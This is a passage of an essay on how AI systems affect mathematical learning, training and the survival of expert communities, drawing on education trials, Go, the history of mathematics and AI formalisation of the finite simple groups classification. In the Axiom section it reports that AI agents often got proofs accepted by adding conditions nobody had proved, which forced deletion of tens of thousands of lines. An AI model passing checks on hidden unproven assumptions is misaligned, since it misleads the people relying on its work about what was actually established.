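The group with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the textbook group on the practice problems, but 17% worse on the exam. Many of them had asked for solutions and copied them, and they didn't think they had learned any less. The group with the tutor did 127% better in practice and about the same as the textbook group on the exam. Holding back the answers prevented the harm, but the extra success in practice produced no measurable gain in learning.

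*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar loss among adults. Shen and Tamkin gave two programming tasks to 52 programmers who had never used Trio, the code library the tasks required, which is for programs that do several things at once. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The group with the assistant also didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions to it.

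The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. The researchers also watched recordings of everyone's screen and grouped the people with the assistant by how they had used it.

| What they did with the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
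| Had it write code, then questioned it until they understood the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |

These groups are tiny and self-selected, so the most curious programmers may simply have asked the best questions. Still, the seven who asked the assistant only about concepts did about as well as the people who had no assistant, even though it would have written everything for them. How people used the tool seems to have mattered at least as much as what it could do.

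Neither trial measured whether people keep going when they are stuck. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance (2026)* did, with 354 people solving fraction problems. Some of them had an AI assistant until the researchers removed it without warning and set three more problems. Those who had been using it did worse on these problems than people who had never had it, and they gave up sooner, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer. A few minutes of fractions is very different from working on a thesis, and people may just have been annoyed at losing the assistant. But doctoral students spend most of their time stuck on a problem, so even a small loss of persistence would be worrying.

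### Trials with university students

*Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a trial at an American university of an AI tutor that helps students with proofs. Thirteen students had said the tutor helped them understand their course. The researchers gave 77 randomly chosen students in a discrete mathematics course access to it after the first of three midterm exams, and gave another 78 access after the second. The first group had higher homework marks while only it had the tutor, but the difference disappeared once everyone had access. Exam marks did not differ significantly at any point.

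The tutor combined a chatbot and a proof reviewer. The chatbot was instructed to ask questions and give partial hints, and it never gave away an answer in the 80 conversations the researchers checked. The proof reviewer commented on particular passages of a proof, but only after the student had written one. Students who used the chatbot more did worse in the third exam, even after allowing for their earlier marks, and Chen and colleagues found no such pattern for the proof reviewer. They warn that this doesn't show that the chatbot lowered anyone's marks, since struggling students are more likely to ask for help. Students could also use any other AI for homework, so it is hard to know what either group was really doing.

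Duchi, Hartog and Sun (2026), in *What's Old Is New*, tried to bring the struggle back by changing how students had to show what they knew. In an introductory probability course at Stanford, they randomly assigned about half the students to weekly tutorials in groups of four. Each student went to the board without notes and solved a problem that resembled one from the homework. One homework problem was to find the chance of a flush in poker (at least five cards of one suit among seven). The tutorial version was to find the chance that two bridge partners hold at least ten cards of one suit between them. A student who had worked out the first could use the same reasoning for the second, but copying an answer from a chatbot would not have helped.

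The tutors marked effort rather than correctness. The other students handed in homework for marking as usual and could attend optional classes. The tutorial group averaged 72.7% on the midterm and 59.5% on the final exam, compared with 58.4% and 50.0% for the other group. These are large effects for a change in teaching, but Duchi and colleagues can't say what caused them. The tutorial students had to attend, so they may have spent more time with a teacher, and they explained their work aloud, which helps people learn with or without AI. But the trial shows that students can still learn to solve problems in 2026 if their course requires it.

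Other trials are more favourable to AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI (2026)*, students who could use AI while they studied did better on a test without it, and kept some of the gain a week later. They didn't rate their own knowledge any higher, so people can apparently underestimate what AI has taught them as well as overestimate it. *StudentBench (2026)* compared AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school, and found equivalent gains among 2,383 participants. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students (2025)*, 165 pupils at five British secondary schools had help in mathematics from either human tutors or a Google model trained for teaching. Pupils helped by the model solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those helped by human tutors.

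Whether an AI gives or withholds answers does not consistently determine whether it helps or harms learning. Two of the tutors that withheld answers produced no gain in exams, and students can learn a great deal from an assistant that would do the work for them, as long as they don't ask it to. Across the trials, marks for work done with AI were a poor guide to what a person could do without it.

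### Years instead of hours

All of these trials tested people on questions whose answers the researchers already knew, over periods from a single session to one term. Research training takes years, and the answers aren't known in advance. A doctoral student has to judge whether a question is worth asking, whether an approach is failing or only slow, and when to give up, and no examiner can mark those judgements within a week. The trials can show that handing the early exercises to machines is a bad idea, but not how much practice, or what kind, a future researcher needs.

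The closest thing to long-term evidence comes from programming contests. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Nobody stops users from using AI there, and Yao couldn't see who did, so he looked for likely signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. He then compared most users with those who had also reached one of two major contests that forbid AI and supervise entrants in person.

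Among users who hadn't reached those contests, those with a stronger trace of AI improved slightly more slowly after ChatGPT appeared, by about 6% less than the average gain. Among university contestants who had started in the AI years, those whose practice had shifted most towards the AI pattern tended to be in higher-scoring teams, although the evidence for this is weak. Yao's explanation is that some people use AI instead of practising, others use it to practise better, and only the second kind reach the contests. This is plausible, but programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt as they get better, with or without AI, so the traces may partly measure skill.

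Yao also describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers. When they later worked without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than colleagues who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than those who hadn't, but more of them did very well or very badly. If mathematics is similar, AI could strengthen established experts while making the training of new ones less reliable, and the first effect would be much easier to notice.

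### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have lived with superhuman machines for a decade. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of it than the other. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and within about a year anyone could download a similar program.

Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a superhuman program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the players' decisions hardly changed for 66 years and then rose. Players also made more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these new moves were more often good. The researchers tested whether players were only memorising the programs' moves, and concluded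 that memory alone couldn't explain the improvement.

*Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, also summarises research on Go, including a natural experiment. Korean players doing military service had no access to the new Go programs and didn't improve significantly, while players with access did, so the programs probably caused the gain. The chess study also cites research in which younger Go players improved much more than older ones, which is encouraging for anyone worried about training.

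There is less agreement about what players learned. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, looked at 749,190 moves and found the largest improvement early in the game, where players also came to agree more with the program's suggestions. Early moves are the most uncertain, but also the easiest to memorise, because the same positions recur.

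The gain seems to have levelled off. According to research cited in the chess study, it reached about two percentage points in less than two years and stayed there. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined the change in the context of four centuries of games. The mix of opening moves shifted sharply in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level, and no new family of openings appeared. His method tracks which openings people choose, not how well they play.

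In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured how strongly the fate of each part of the board depends on the others, because strong dependence makes a position hard to play. Interdependence in professional games increased, most of all from 2016 to 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. The increase began around 2008, when programs were still much weaker than professionals, so AlphaGo can't be the whole cause. Professionals still haven't fully mastered these positions, since their error rate rises as fights accumulate.

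Go programs freely show the best move and the chance of winning, and usually leave the player to work out why. Professionals did not get worse, although the high-school trial suggests they should have. This is probably because they were already experts, or close to it, and had to play every tournament game without help. A match, like one of the Stanford tutorials, soon exposes a player who copies moves without understanding them, because an opponent will do something else.

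Mathematics has no equivalent of Go matches. Each game of Go is new, however strong the machines are, but a theorem needs to be proved only once, and nobody gets the same credit for proving it again after a machine has. Go therefore shows that experts can keep learning when machines are far better than they are, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when machines take over the work through which beginners become experts.

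### Thesis problems that a model can solve

A thesis problem trains a doctoral student and lets them prove that they can contribute something new. Students can still learn from a problem that a machine has solved, just as they have always learned from textbook exercises with known answers. András Juhász of Oxford argues similarly in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but shouldn't keep problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working. A model that had already solved a thesis problem could even give the student hints when they were stuck.

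If a machine can solve a doctoral student's problem, a solution no longer shows that the student has contributed something, and the student loses much of the reason to struggle with it for three years. Most people would find it hard to spend that long on a problem a computer could solve in a few hours, and their supervisors would find it hard to tell whether they had.

This question stopped being hypothetical in 2026. In February, AI models solved more than half of the ten research questions in the first round of First Proof, according to Quanta Magazine, which likened this to finishing graduate school. In May, Gowers (2026), in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, described how the model had greatly improved a known bound in number theory. He wrote that it did this doctoral-level research in about an hour, and that he contributed no serious mathematics. According to The Decoder's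 *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research*, a junior researcher involved in the work called the key idea "completely original".

Gowers concluded from this that supervisors can no longer start new students on fairly gentle problems, as they often have, if a model can solve them. To contribute something, a beginner now has to prove what the models can't, which is much harder than what any earlier generation had to do at the start.

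By October others were describing the same thing as normal. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) of MIT write that language models can produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no help from a mathematician, and that some young people are having second thoughts about entering the field. Twenty-four mathematicians had met at Harvard in September to work out how doctoral programmes should change.

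Supervisors meanwhile give students conflicting advice. Rivera requires his students to tell him whether and how they use AI in their studies and research. In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Tarik Aougab reports that some advisers are telling students to stop learning mathematics the old way and adapt completely to the new tools. He thinks this is as misguided as it would have been to stop teaching integration once software could do it. He can't remember needing to solve a differential equation exactly in his research, but he says the practice helped him develop as a mathematician. In Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026), a group of researchers in symplectic geometry consider doctoral students the most affected by AI in mathematics, both professionally and psychologically. They hope their advice will be useful, but acknowledge that the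 guidelines may soon be obsolete.

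## What is lost when a community of experts disappears?

If too few students train as mathematicians, retiring experts will eventually have no successors. To explore how much would be lost with them, Gowers imagines a world without AI in which a pandemic kills every mathematician and nobody else. The whole literature would survive, but he thinks that nobody would know what to do with it and that reviving the subject would take decades.

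Gowers then changes the story to match his main worry about AI. Nobody dies, but AI leaves people with no motive to become experts, and after a decade or two the literature has grown enormously and no community understands any part of it. He compares this to areas of mathematics that survive only in old papers nobody reads, though he won't name one in case somebody still loves it.

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto described a similar future in August 2026, in a talk called "The End of Mathematics" at a meeting of mathematicians in OpenAI's offices. According to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026), he thought there was a chance that human expertise in the subject would be "totally lost". He considers this unlikely but wants mathematicians to act now to prevent it.

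The survivors of the pandemic want to recover mathematics but have nobody to teach them. In the version with AI, there are many teachers at first, but eventually they have no students. In both cases, the loss is serious only if mathematicians know a good deal that isn't in their papers.

### What papers leave out

Tacit knowledge is know-how that experts pass on in person and don't write down. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who made the idea famous, said that we can know more than we can tell. The sociologist Harry Collins supplied the standard example in 1974. He followed laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser and found that none managed it from written sources alone. The people who succeeded had been in touch with someone who already had a working laser.

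Even a short mathematical statement can depend on what its readers already know, though a proof should be easier to copy than a laser because everything it needs can be written down. In 1742 Christian Goldbach suggested to Leonhard Euler that every whole number greater than 2 is the sum of three primes. Under the modern definition of a prime, this is false for 3, 4 and 5, because the smallest sum of three primes is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. But Goldbach counted 1 as a prime, so for him 3 was 1 + 1 + 1 and 5 was 1 + 1 + 3.

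Historians can easily recover a convention as common as Goldbach's. Specialist papers contain many smaller ones, and the people who know them may never have thought to write them down. When Thurston was a student, his field had published theorems that everyone in it knew to be false. An outsider could not have discovered this by reading them. When Thurston read papers in his own subject, he would look over several paragraphs of equations, recognise the idea they supported, and feel that he could write out the details more easily than he could follow the author's. He compared such a paper to a toaster with a 16-page manual, which is little trouble to someone who already understands toasters.

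He didn't think this was equally true in every field. He found it hard to write a document about geometry that reflects how people actually think, but he had the impression that documents in some more algebraic subjects come much closer to carrying the life of the field. So a pandemic would probably damage some parts of mathematics much more than others.

The Dutch mathematician Bartel van der Waerden had made a similar argument about ancient Greece in *Science Awakening* (1954). Greek geometers wrote in a style that was very hard to learn from without a teacher. This caused no trouble while each generation could explain the methods to the next, but once the teaching was interrupted and only the books remained, almost nobody could get beyond them. Such a loss isn't always permanent, but recovery can take a very long time. European mathematicians in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries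 learned a great deal from Archimedes and Apollonius, who had been dead for some 1,800 years, and then went well beyond them.

### Foliations

The study of foliations, Thurston's own first field, lost its researchers much more quickly, while all of them were still alive. A foliation fills a space with layers that never cross, like the pages of a closed book. You can cover the surface of a doughnut with circles that run around the tube, side by side. Nothing similar works on the surface of a ball, where lines of latitude, for example, shrink to points at the poles.

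The Euler characteristic explains the difference. If you divide a surface into patches, it is the number of corners minus edges plus patches. A cube, which has the same overall shape as a ball, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A doughnut can be made from a 3 by 3 grid of squares by joining opposite sides, which gives 9 − 18 + 9 = 0. Thurston proved that a closed space of any dimension has a foliation with layers one dimension lower than the space exactly when this number is zero.

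William Thurston proved several dramatic theorems about foliations within a few years in the 1970s, and other mathematicians started to leave the field. Some told him they were giving or getting advice to stay out of it because he was cleaning it out. People also told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Graduate students stopped studying foliations, and he soon moved on too. In 1994 he wrote that he thought few mathematicians understood anything close to the state of the art of the 1970s, though parts of the theory were still thriving.

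William Thurston gave two reasons why mathematicians left foliation theory, though he was sure it still had good questions. He had written his papers in a conventional, formidable style that assumed a background most readers didn't have, with cryptic remarks such as that a certain invariant "measures the helical wobble of a foliation". He had also thought his colleagues wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and needed theorems of their own to prove to earn professional credit.

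AI systems have brought back both conditions on a much larger scale. They produce proofs that are hard to read, and they prove theorems that people in a field might otherwise have proved. The mathematicians who left foliations did not lack talent or teachers, so their case resembles Gowers's version with AI more than the pandemic.

Thurston handled his next subject, three-dimensional spaces and their geometry, differently. He sent out notes from his course in which he tried to convey how he really thought, and his mailing list grew to about 1,200 people. Seminars around the world worked through the notes, and often wrote back that they had spent weeks on the details of one section and could have used more explanation. The field flourished. The two subjects differ in many ways, and Thurston was recalling his own influence, but the comparison suggests that the way people present a burst of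 new theorems affects whether others stay in the field.

### The Italian geometers

In the decades around 1900, a group of mathematicians in Italy classified algebraic surfaces, which are defined by polynomial equations. Guido Castelnuovo and Federigo Enriques did much of the work together, and Francesco Severi became the school's most powerful figure. In *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry*, De Toffoli and Fontanari (2024) call the classification a historic breakthrough. Their account starts with "seeing", because these geometers relied heavily on a trained ability to see that something had to be true. The school had standards for when such an insight was good enough, but nobody had written them down in a form that an outsider could apply.

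Problems appeared in the school's later work. One concerned nodes, sharp points like the one where the tips of two cones meet. The double cone *x*² + *y*² = *z*² has degree 2 and one node, and no surface of that degree has more. The maximum is 4 for degree 3, 16 for degree 4 and 31 for degree 5. In 1946 Severi published a claimed proof that a surface of degree 6 has at most 52 nodes. The encyclopedia article *Italian school of algebraic geometry* contrasts this with the Barth sextic, which has 65, and also describes a 1934 claim of Severi's that David Mumford disproved in 1968. Severi didn't accept that his arguments were inadequate, which led to some bitter disputes.

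Severi and Enriques also argued from 1921 to 1949 about whether they had a valid, purely algebraic proof of one central theorem. Henri Poincaré had proved it in 1910 using analysis, so nobody doubted the result. Mumford later wrote that nobody had an algebraic proof until 1960, and that the controversy had obscured this.

By the 1940s, mathematicians elsewhere had begun to doubt the Italian school's foundations, and André Weil and Oscar Zariski developed new ones. Zariski set out to write a survey of the school's work, became unhappy with the proofs, and decided that the whole structure needed rebuilding with algebra. He was well placed to do this because he had studied in Rome with Castelnuovo, one of the people who built it. Most of the school's results, including the classification of surfaces, turned out to be right.

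This story only partly supports the case for living communities, though their defenders often cite it. Severi made his mistakes while the school was still active, and its members failed to stop him. The school's unwritten standards had worked well for Castelnuovo and for Enriques early in his career, but they gave outsiders no way to tell a reliable result from an unreliable one. A proof assistant would have settled disputes about reliability quickly. But Zariski became convinced in Rome that the Italian work contained something worth saving, and no proof assistant could have given him that conviction.

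### The enormous theorem

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups has depended heavily on a small number of people. A group is a collection of transformations that you can combine and undo. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Simple groups are the ones that can't be broken down any further, and every finite group is built from them, somewhat as whole numbers are built from primes.

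Under the classification theorem, every finite simple group is a group with a prime number of elements, a group of even reorderings of five or more objects, a member of one of sixteen other infinite families, or one of 26 exceptions. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. About 100 people wrote the proof, mostly between 1950 and the early 1980s, in roughly 500 articles totaling 10,000 to 15,000 pages.

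Daniel Gorenstein, who had proposed the overall strategy for classifying the finite simple groups, announced in 1983 that the proof was finished. One part was missing, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied it in 2004 in 1,221 pages. During those two decades, an outsider who relied on the literature alone could not easily have learned about the gap.

The experts worried about what would happen after them. Solomon, who helped prove the theorem, recounts that in 1981 Gorenstein and Richard Lyons agreed that someone should write out the whole proof in a single series of volumes. Gorenstein died in 1992, and the rewriting still isn't finished. The University of Warwick's *Classification of Finite Simple Groups* describes a small group of people working on it, including Warwick's Inna Capdeboscq. In 2015, Scientific American reported on another part of the effort to preserve the proof,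 a 350-page guide by Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon.

Some accounts exaggerate by claiming that nobody understands the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups. In a comment on an article in the online magazine Plus, someone who appears to be Solomon objected that John Thompson, Aschbacher and Lyons understood it at least as well as Gorenstein had, and that Smith and the commenter came close. Even by this account, only a handful of people had an overview of the longest proof in mathematics.

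In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a formal proof of the entire classification of finite simple groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, lists 715 papers and books.

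The work went quickly, but the Chinese technology site Synced reports in *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) that the agents often proved a statement only after adding a condition that nobody had proved. Lean accepted these proofs because the statements with the extra conditions were true. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that rested on them.

### What the formal proof turned up

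Axiom found many small mistakes in the published proof, such as misprints and missing conditions, and 34 departures from the literature that it considered noteworthy. One of the departures concerned a statement by Aschbacher and Smith that two quantities are always equal. An agent found a case in which one of them is 1 while the equation required it to be 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality was easy, but a later step had used the equation, so the team had to extend an earlier argument to cover the remaining cases.

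The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cook (2026) describes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* as a key component of the classification. Seven cards can show what "unbalanced" means. The reorderings of the cards that use an even number of swaps form a group. One of them swaps cards 1 and 2 and also cards 3 and 4, so doing it twice changes nothing. The reorderings that commute with this one, meaning that it doesn't matter which is done first, form a smaller group. Three of these move cards 5, 6 and 7 around in a circle or leave everything in place. Together, these three form a normal subgroup of the smaller group, the kind of part by which a group can be broken down, and its size is odd. The full group is simple, so its only normal subgroup of odd size is the trivial one. A group with this sort of mismatch is unbalanced, and the theorem determines which groups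 can be.

In a proof published in 1986, John Walter assumed that a certain operation, applied to groups in a particular family, always gives groups in the same family. According to Synced, the agents found a counterexample. It is a group of 58,800 elements, which are 2 by 2 grids of numbers from a number system of size 49. That system contains a smaller one of size 7, and the operation can lead to the corresponding group of 168 elements, which Walter had left out of his family.

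The theorem was still true, but this proof, which mathematicians had relied on for 40 years, didn't work. Axiom consulted Lyons and Solomon. A theory Solomon had published in 1976 provided the key idea for getting round the gap, and the agents constructed and formalised a new result that completed the argument. Axiom's mathematicians later noticed a shorter route that didn't need the new result.

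This episode supports both sides. The living experts had not noticed the error, although the theorem was central to their subject, so a community can preserve mistakes along with knowledge. They were still right that the theorem was true, as the Italians mostly were about their theorems. When Axiom's agents got stuck, the company turned to two of the few people who knew the area. If it had started 20 years later, it might have had nobody to ask. But the idea that got the agents past the gap had been in print since 1976, and it is unclear whether they could have found it unaided.

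A team led from Tsinghua University had a similar experience with a smaller part of the same proof. The science journalist Han Yangmei explains in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (2026) that mathematicians had written it for other specialists, so they left out conditions they had already mentioned and expected readers to know when two definitions were equivalent. The team's AI system had to make all of this explicit, and it also resolved a conflict between the definitions in two classic works. It produced about 994,000 lines of formal proof in seven months. In September a member of the team said that formalising the whole classification was still a very long way off. Less than eight weeks later, Axiom announced that it had done so.

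### Dismissed professors and bombed buildings

Stories about single fields can't show how much of the damage came from losing the people, so economists have looked for universities that lost experts for reasons unrelated to the state of their research. The best-known cases are in Nazi Germany.

In April 1933 Germany's new government began to dismiss Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from universities. Within about a year, roughly 18% of the country's mathematics professors lost their posts. Some departments lost nobody, but Göttingen, perhaps the best in the world, lost more than half of its professors. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Fabian Waldinger used the dismissals to study people who completed mathematics doctorates in Germany between 1923 and 1938. He compared the change in students' careers at departments that lost professors with the change at departments that didn't. Anything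 that affected all German students, such as the economy or politics, should show up in both groups.

Students did much worse in departments that lost good professors, even though the dismissals removed no books from the libraries. Waldinger found that when the quality of a department's professors was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much departments typically differ), its students were 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become full professors. Their work also received more citations over their lifetimes.

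In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger compared how dismissals in the 1930s and Allied bombing during the war affected physics, chemistry and mathematics departments. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.21 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10% of its buildings reduced it by 0.05. The bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980.

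Mathematicians need little more than an office and a library, so it is no surprise that losing people did more harm than losing buildings. It is more telling that the effects of losing people lasted nearly half a century, long after new professors had filled all the empty posts. Losing outstanding scientists was particularly harmful. A likely reason is that good scientists attract and choose good successors, so a department that loses them hires less well for a long time.

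*Peer Effects in Science* (2012), another of Waldinger's studies, however, found no evidence that scientists who kept their jobs in Germany published less when their departments lost colleagues, even very good ones. The dismissals therefore did their damage mainly through students and later hiring. If mathematics lost experts gradually, the remaining mathematicians might notice little change in their own work for years, while the loss was already affecting their students.

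These studies measure the losses to individual departments, not to the world as a whole. Many of the dismissed mathematicians continued working in other countries, and much of the knowledge at Göttingen survived in places like New York and Princeton. Gowers's stories differ because the experts have no other country to go to.

### When the experts arrive all at once

The collapse of the Soviet Union was a shock in the opposite direction. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, many of them to the United States. They had worked largely apart from the West and had different strengths. Soviet mathematics was strong in differential equations, for example, and focused much less on statistics. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (George Borjas and Kirk Doran, 2012) uses this difference to compare Americans whose research overlapped with the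 newcomers' to those whose research didn't, before and after 1992.

The Americans with the most overlap published less than they otherwise would have. They were more likely to move to lower-ranked universities or stop publishing, and less likely to write very influential papers. The newcomers' own papers made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that American mathematics as a whole became much larger. Neither university posts nor space in leading journals had grown to match the number of good mathematicians.

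AI systems resemble a sudden arrival of very strong competitors in every field at once. They don't occupy posts, so they can't displace anyone in quite the same way, but they can solve the problems that people need to solve to earn posts. More importantly, the Soviet mathematicians joined the community. They supervised students, refereed papers and ran seminars, so the country had at least as many experts as before, though some were different people. If AI systems displaced the same number of people, no newcomers would take over their share of this work unless the machines could do it too.

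In *Immigration and Ideas* (2015), Ina Ganguli found that American citations of papers Russian scientists had written in the Soviet era increased after the scientists moved to the United States, compared with citations of similar papers by others. Many of the papers had been available for years, but people made more use of them once the author was nearby to explain them, or perhaps just to mention them.

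### Reviving a dead field with AI

Gowers was right to set his pandemic in a world without AI, because AI weakens the argument considerably. Collins's laser builders and the Americans who overlooked Soviet papers had no AI trained on the literature to answer their questions. A survivor today could ask one what a term meant in 1975, which later papers corrected a theorem, and how to get started on the subject. If AI explains mathematics as well as some mathematicians already report, people might revive the subject in years instead of decades.

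Axiom's project is the closest thing there has been to a trial run. Its agents worked through decades of papers, supplied conditions the authors had left out, and found errors the experts had missed. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, from November, describes a formal version of a much tidier source, a 7,500-page reference work on the foundations of modern algebraic geometry, the subject that Zariski and others rebuilt after the Italian school declined. In that field, at least, people no longer have to rely on a professor's word that a basic theorem is correct.

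AI systems also seem able to pick up some of a field's know-how from its papers. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick, which replaces a space with a related layered object, much like a foliation, and he has used it in unexpected places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he writes that it turned up in two of OpenAI's October solutions, on problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". People are supposed to learn from other people where a trick might work, but OpenAI's model had apparently learned this from the literature.

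Nobody has yet used AI to revive a field that had no living experts, and the evidence so far comes from subjects in which people could still answer questions. To test whether it can be done, good students who know nothing about an abandoned subject could try to learn it using only AI and the old papers, and a retired specialist could then judge how well they understood it. The result would matter beyond mathematics, and the test will become harder to run as the specialists die.

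A revival would also depend on what the papers contain. The pandemic leaves behind papers by people who were trying, with mixed success, to explain themselves to one another, while the literature in Gowers's other story is mostly the work of machines. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who is very optimistic about AI, writes in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) that the deepest AI proofs have so far come with a badly written paper or none, and give little clue to where their ideas came from. He quotes Peter Scholze's comparison of record-breaking elliptic curves, equations whose rank measures how rich their set of fraction solutions is. The human record of rank 29 came with a geometric explanation, but the newer curves of rank 30 and 31 came only with equations. If machines don't learn to explain their proofs better, a community that died out in 2030 would leave far more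 theorems than one that died out in 2020, but perhaps fewer ideas about how to find them.

Mathematicians have so far supplied some of the missing ideas. In August 2026, OpenAI's model constructed an infinite group that no finite structure can approximate. Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, whose earlier papers the model had connected, soon published a simpler and more general treatment. Thom told The Washington Post that summer that the new concepts had emerged when people engaged with the proof, and that AI wasn't yet producing them. The field moves quickly, so this may not stay true.

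AI therefore weakens the claim that the literature would be useless without the people who wrote it more than it weakens the other parts of the argument. Even with a perfect machine to teach them, new experts would need years of training, and the German departments show that it can take decades to rebuild a group that is good at choosing and training its successors. Knowing that theorems are correct also doesn't show which of them deserve attention. The Soviet papers needed someone to recommend them, and the Italian geometers' work needed Zariski.

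Motive is the hardest part to replace. The people in the pandemic story would presumably be desperate to have mathematics back, and an AI system could help them enormously. But the mathematicians who left foliations could have returned at any time, since they had the papers and the ability, and they could ask Thurston. Most didn't, because they no longer saw what they would gain from it.

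## Would people keep mathematics alive as a culture?

People sing, paint and play chess even though nobody needs them to and most earn nothing from it. Perhaps mathematics could survive in the same way after machines took over proving theorems. That would depend on what people had to keep doing and how many were willing to do it.

Etingof and Gerovitch want mathematicians to care less about owning results and more about looking after a "shared mathematical culture". That culture includes a tradition of questions and a sense of which ones are worth asking. It also includes teaching in schools and universities, books and lectures for the public, and the ideas that trained people carry into other subjects. Research mathematicians contribute to all of this, but some of it could continue without them.

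### Which parts need researchers?

School teaching would suffer least. A teacher can show a class why the first *n* odd numbers add up to a square without having worked on an open problem. Universities also taught mathematics for centuries before anyone paid them to do research in it. In *Math after AI* (Windows on Theory, 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak notes that medieval universities remained largely teaching institutions, and that states began to pay scientists for pure research only from the seventeenth century. He adds that we remember Euclid and the ninth-century scholar al-Khwarizmi more for organising known results than for discovering new ones.

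Advanced teaching is a harder case. Brune and van Erven (2026) argue in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for the Netherlands, that the subject is worth teaching for the joy of discovery, a researcher's own taste and a community that argues together. That is probably truer of a doctoral seminar than of a first calculus course, where students mainly need someone who explains well. But somebody has to teach the future lecturers, and a person who has never been stuck on an unsolved problem can't easily tell students what that is like.

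Researchers also do much of the work of explaining mathematics to the public. Gresham College in London has offered free lectures since 1597, and in November Goriely (2026) used one, *The End of Mathematics?*, to explain recent AI and ask what it means for people who devote their lives to the subject. The mathematics department at Oxford, where he works, runs a festival, an online club and masterclasses for local schools. Enthusiasts and journalists could take over most of this work. They already write many of the popular articles, but usually about what mathematicians are doing now, and they call mathematicians to ask about it. If there were no mathematicians to call, popular mathematics would become more like popular history.

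AI might make mathematics more popular for a while. Aougab concedes in *Navigating the AI crisis* that it can raise public interest in the subject, but thinks it can also endanger the usual ways people learn to do it.

A puzzle about Königsberg shows how ideas get from mathematics into other subjects. The city had four districts joined by seven bridges, and people wondered whether a walk could cross every bridge exactly once. Leonhard Euler noticed that whenever you enter a district mid-walk you also have to leave it, which uses up bridges in pairs, so only the districts where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges. In Königsberg one district had five and the others had three, so no such walk exists.

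Asvin G. (2026) argues in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* that mathematics advances as a culture because a named idea can pass from one mind to another. One example is Euler's way of reducing a city to points and connections, which now underlies PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. Ideas like this spread through people who know them well enough to recognise a new use. Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, reports a similar view from Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, which lists translating discoveries into wider use as one of the jobs that will still need human expertise. This work takes serious training but doesn't require proving new theorems.

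The tradition of questions and taste depends most on researchers. Enthusiasts could preserve a collection of old problems indefinitely, as they do with chess puzzles. But people learn which new questions deserve ten years of work by spending years on questions, including some that turn out to be dull, and by arguing about the results with others who have done the same. If nobody did this any more, people would stop adding to the collection.

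### What chess and Go show

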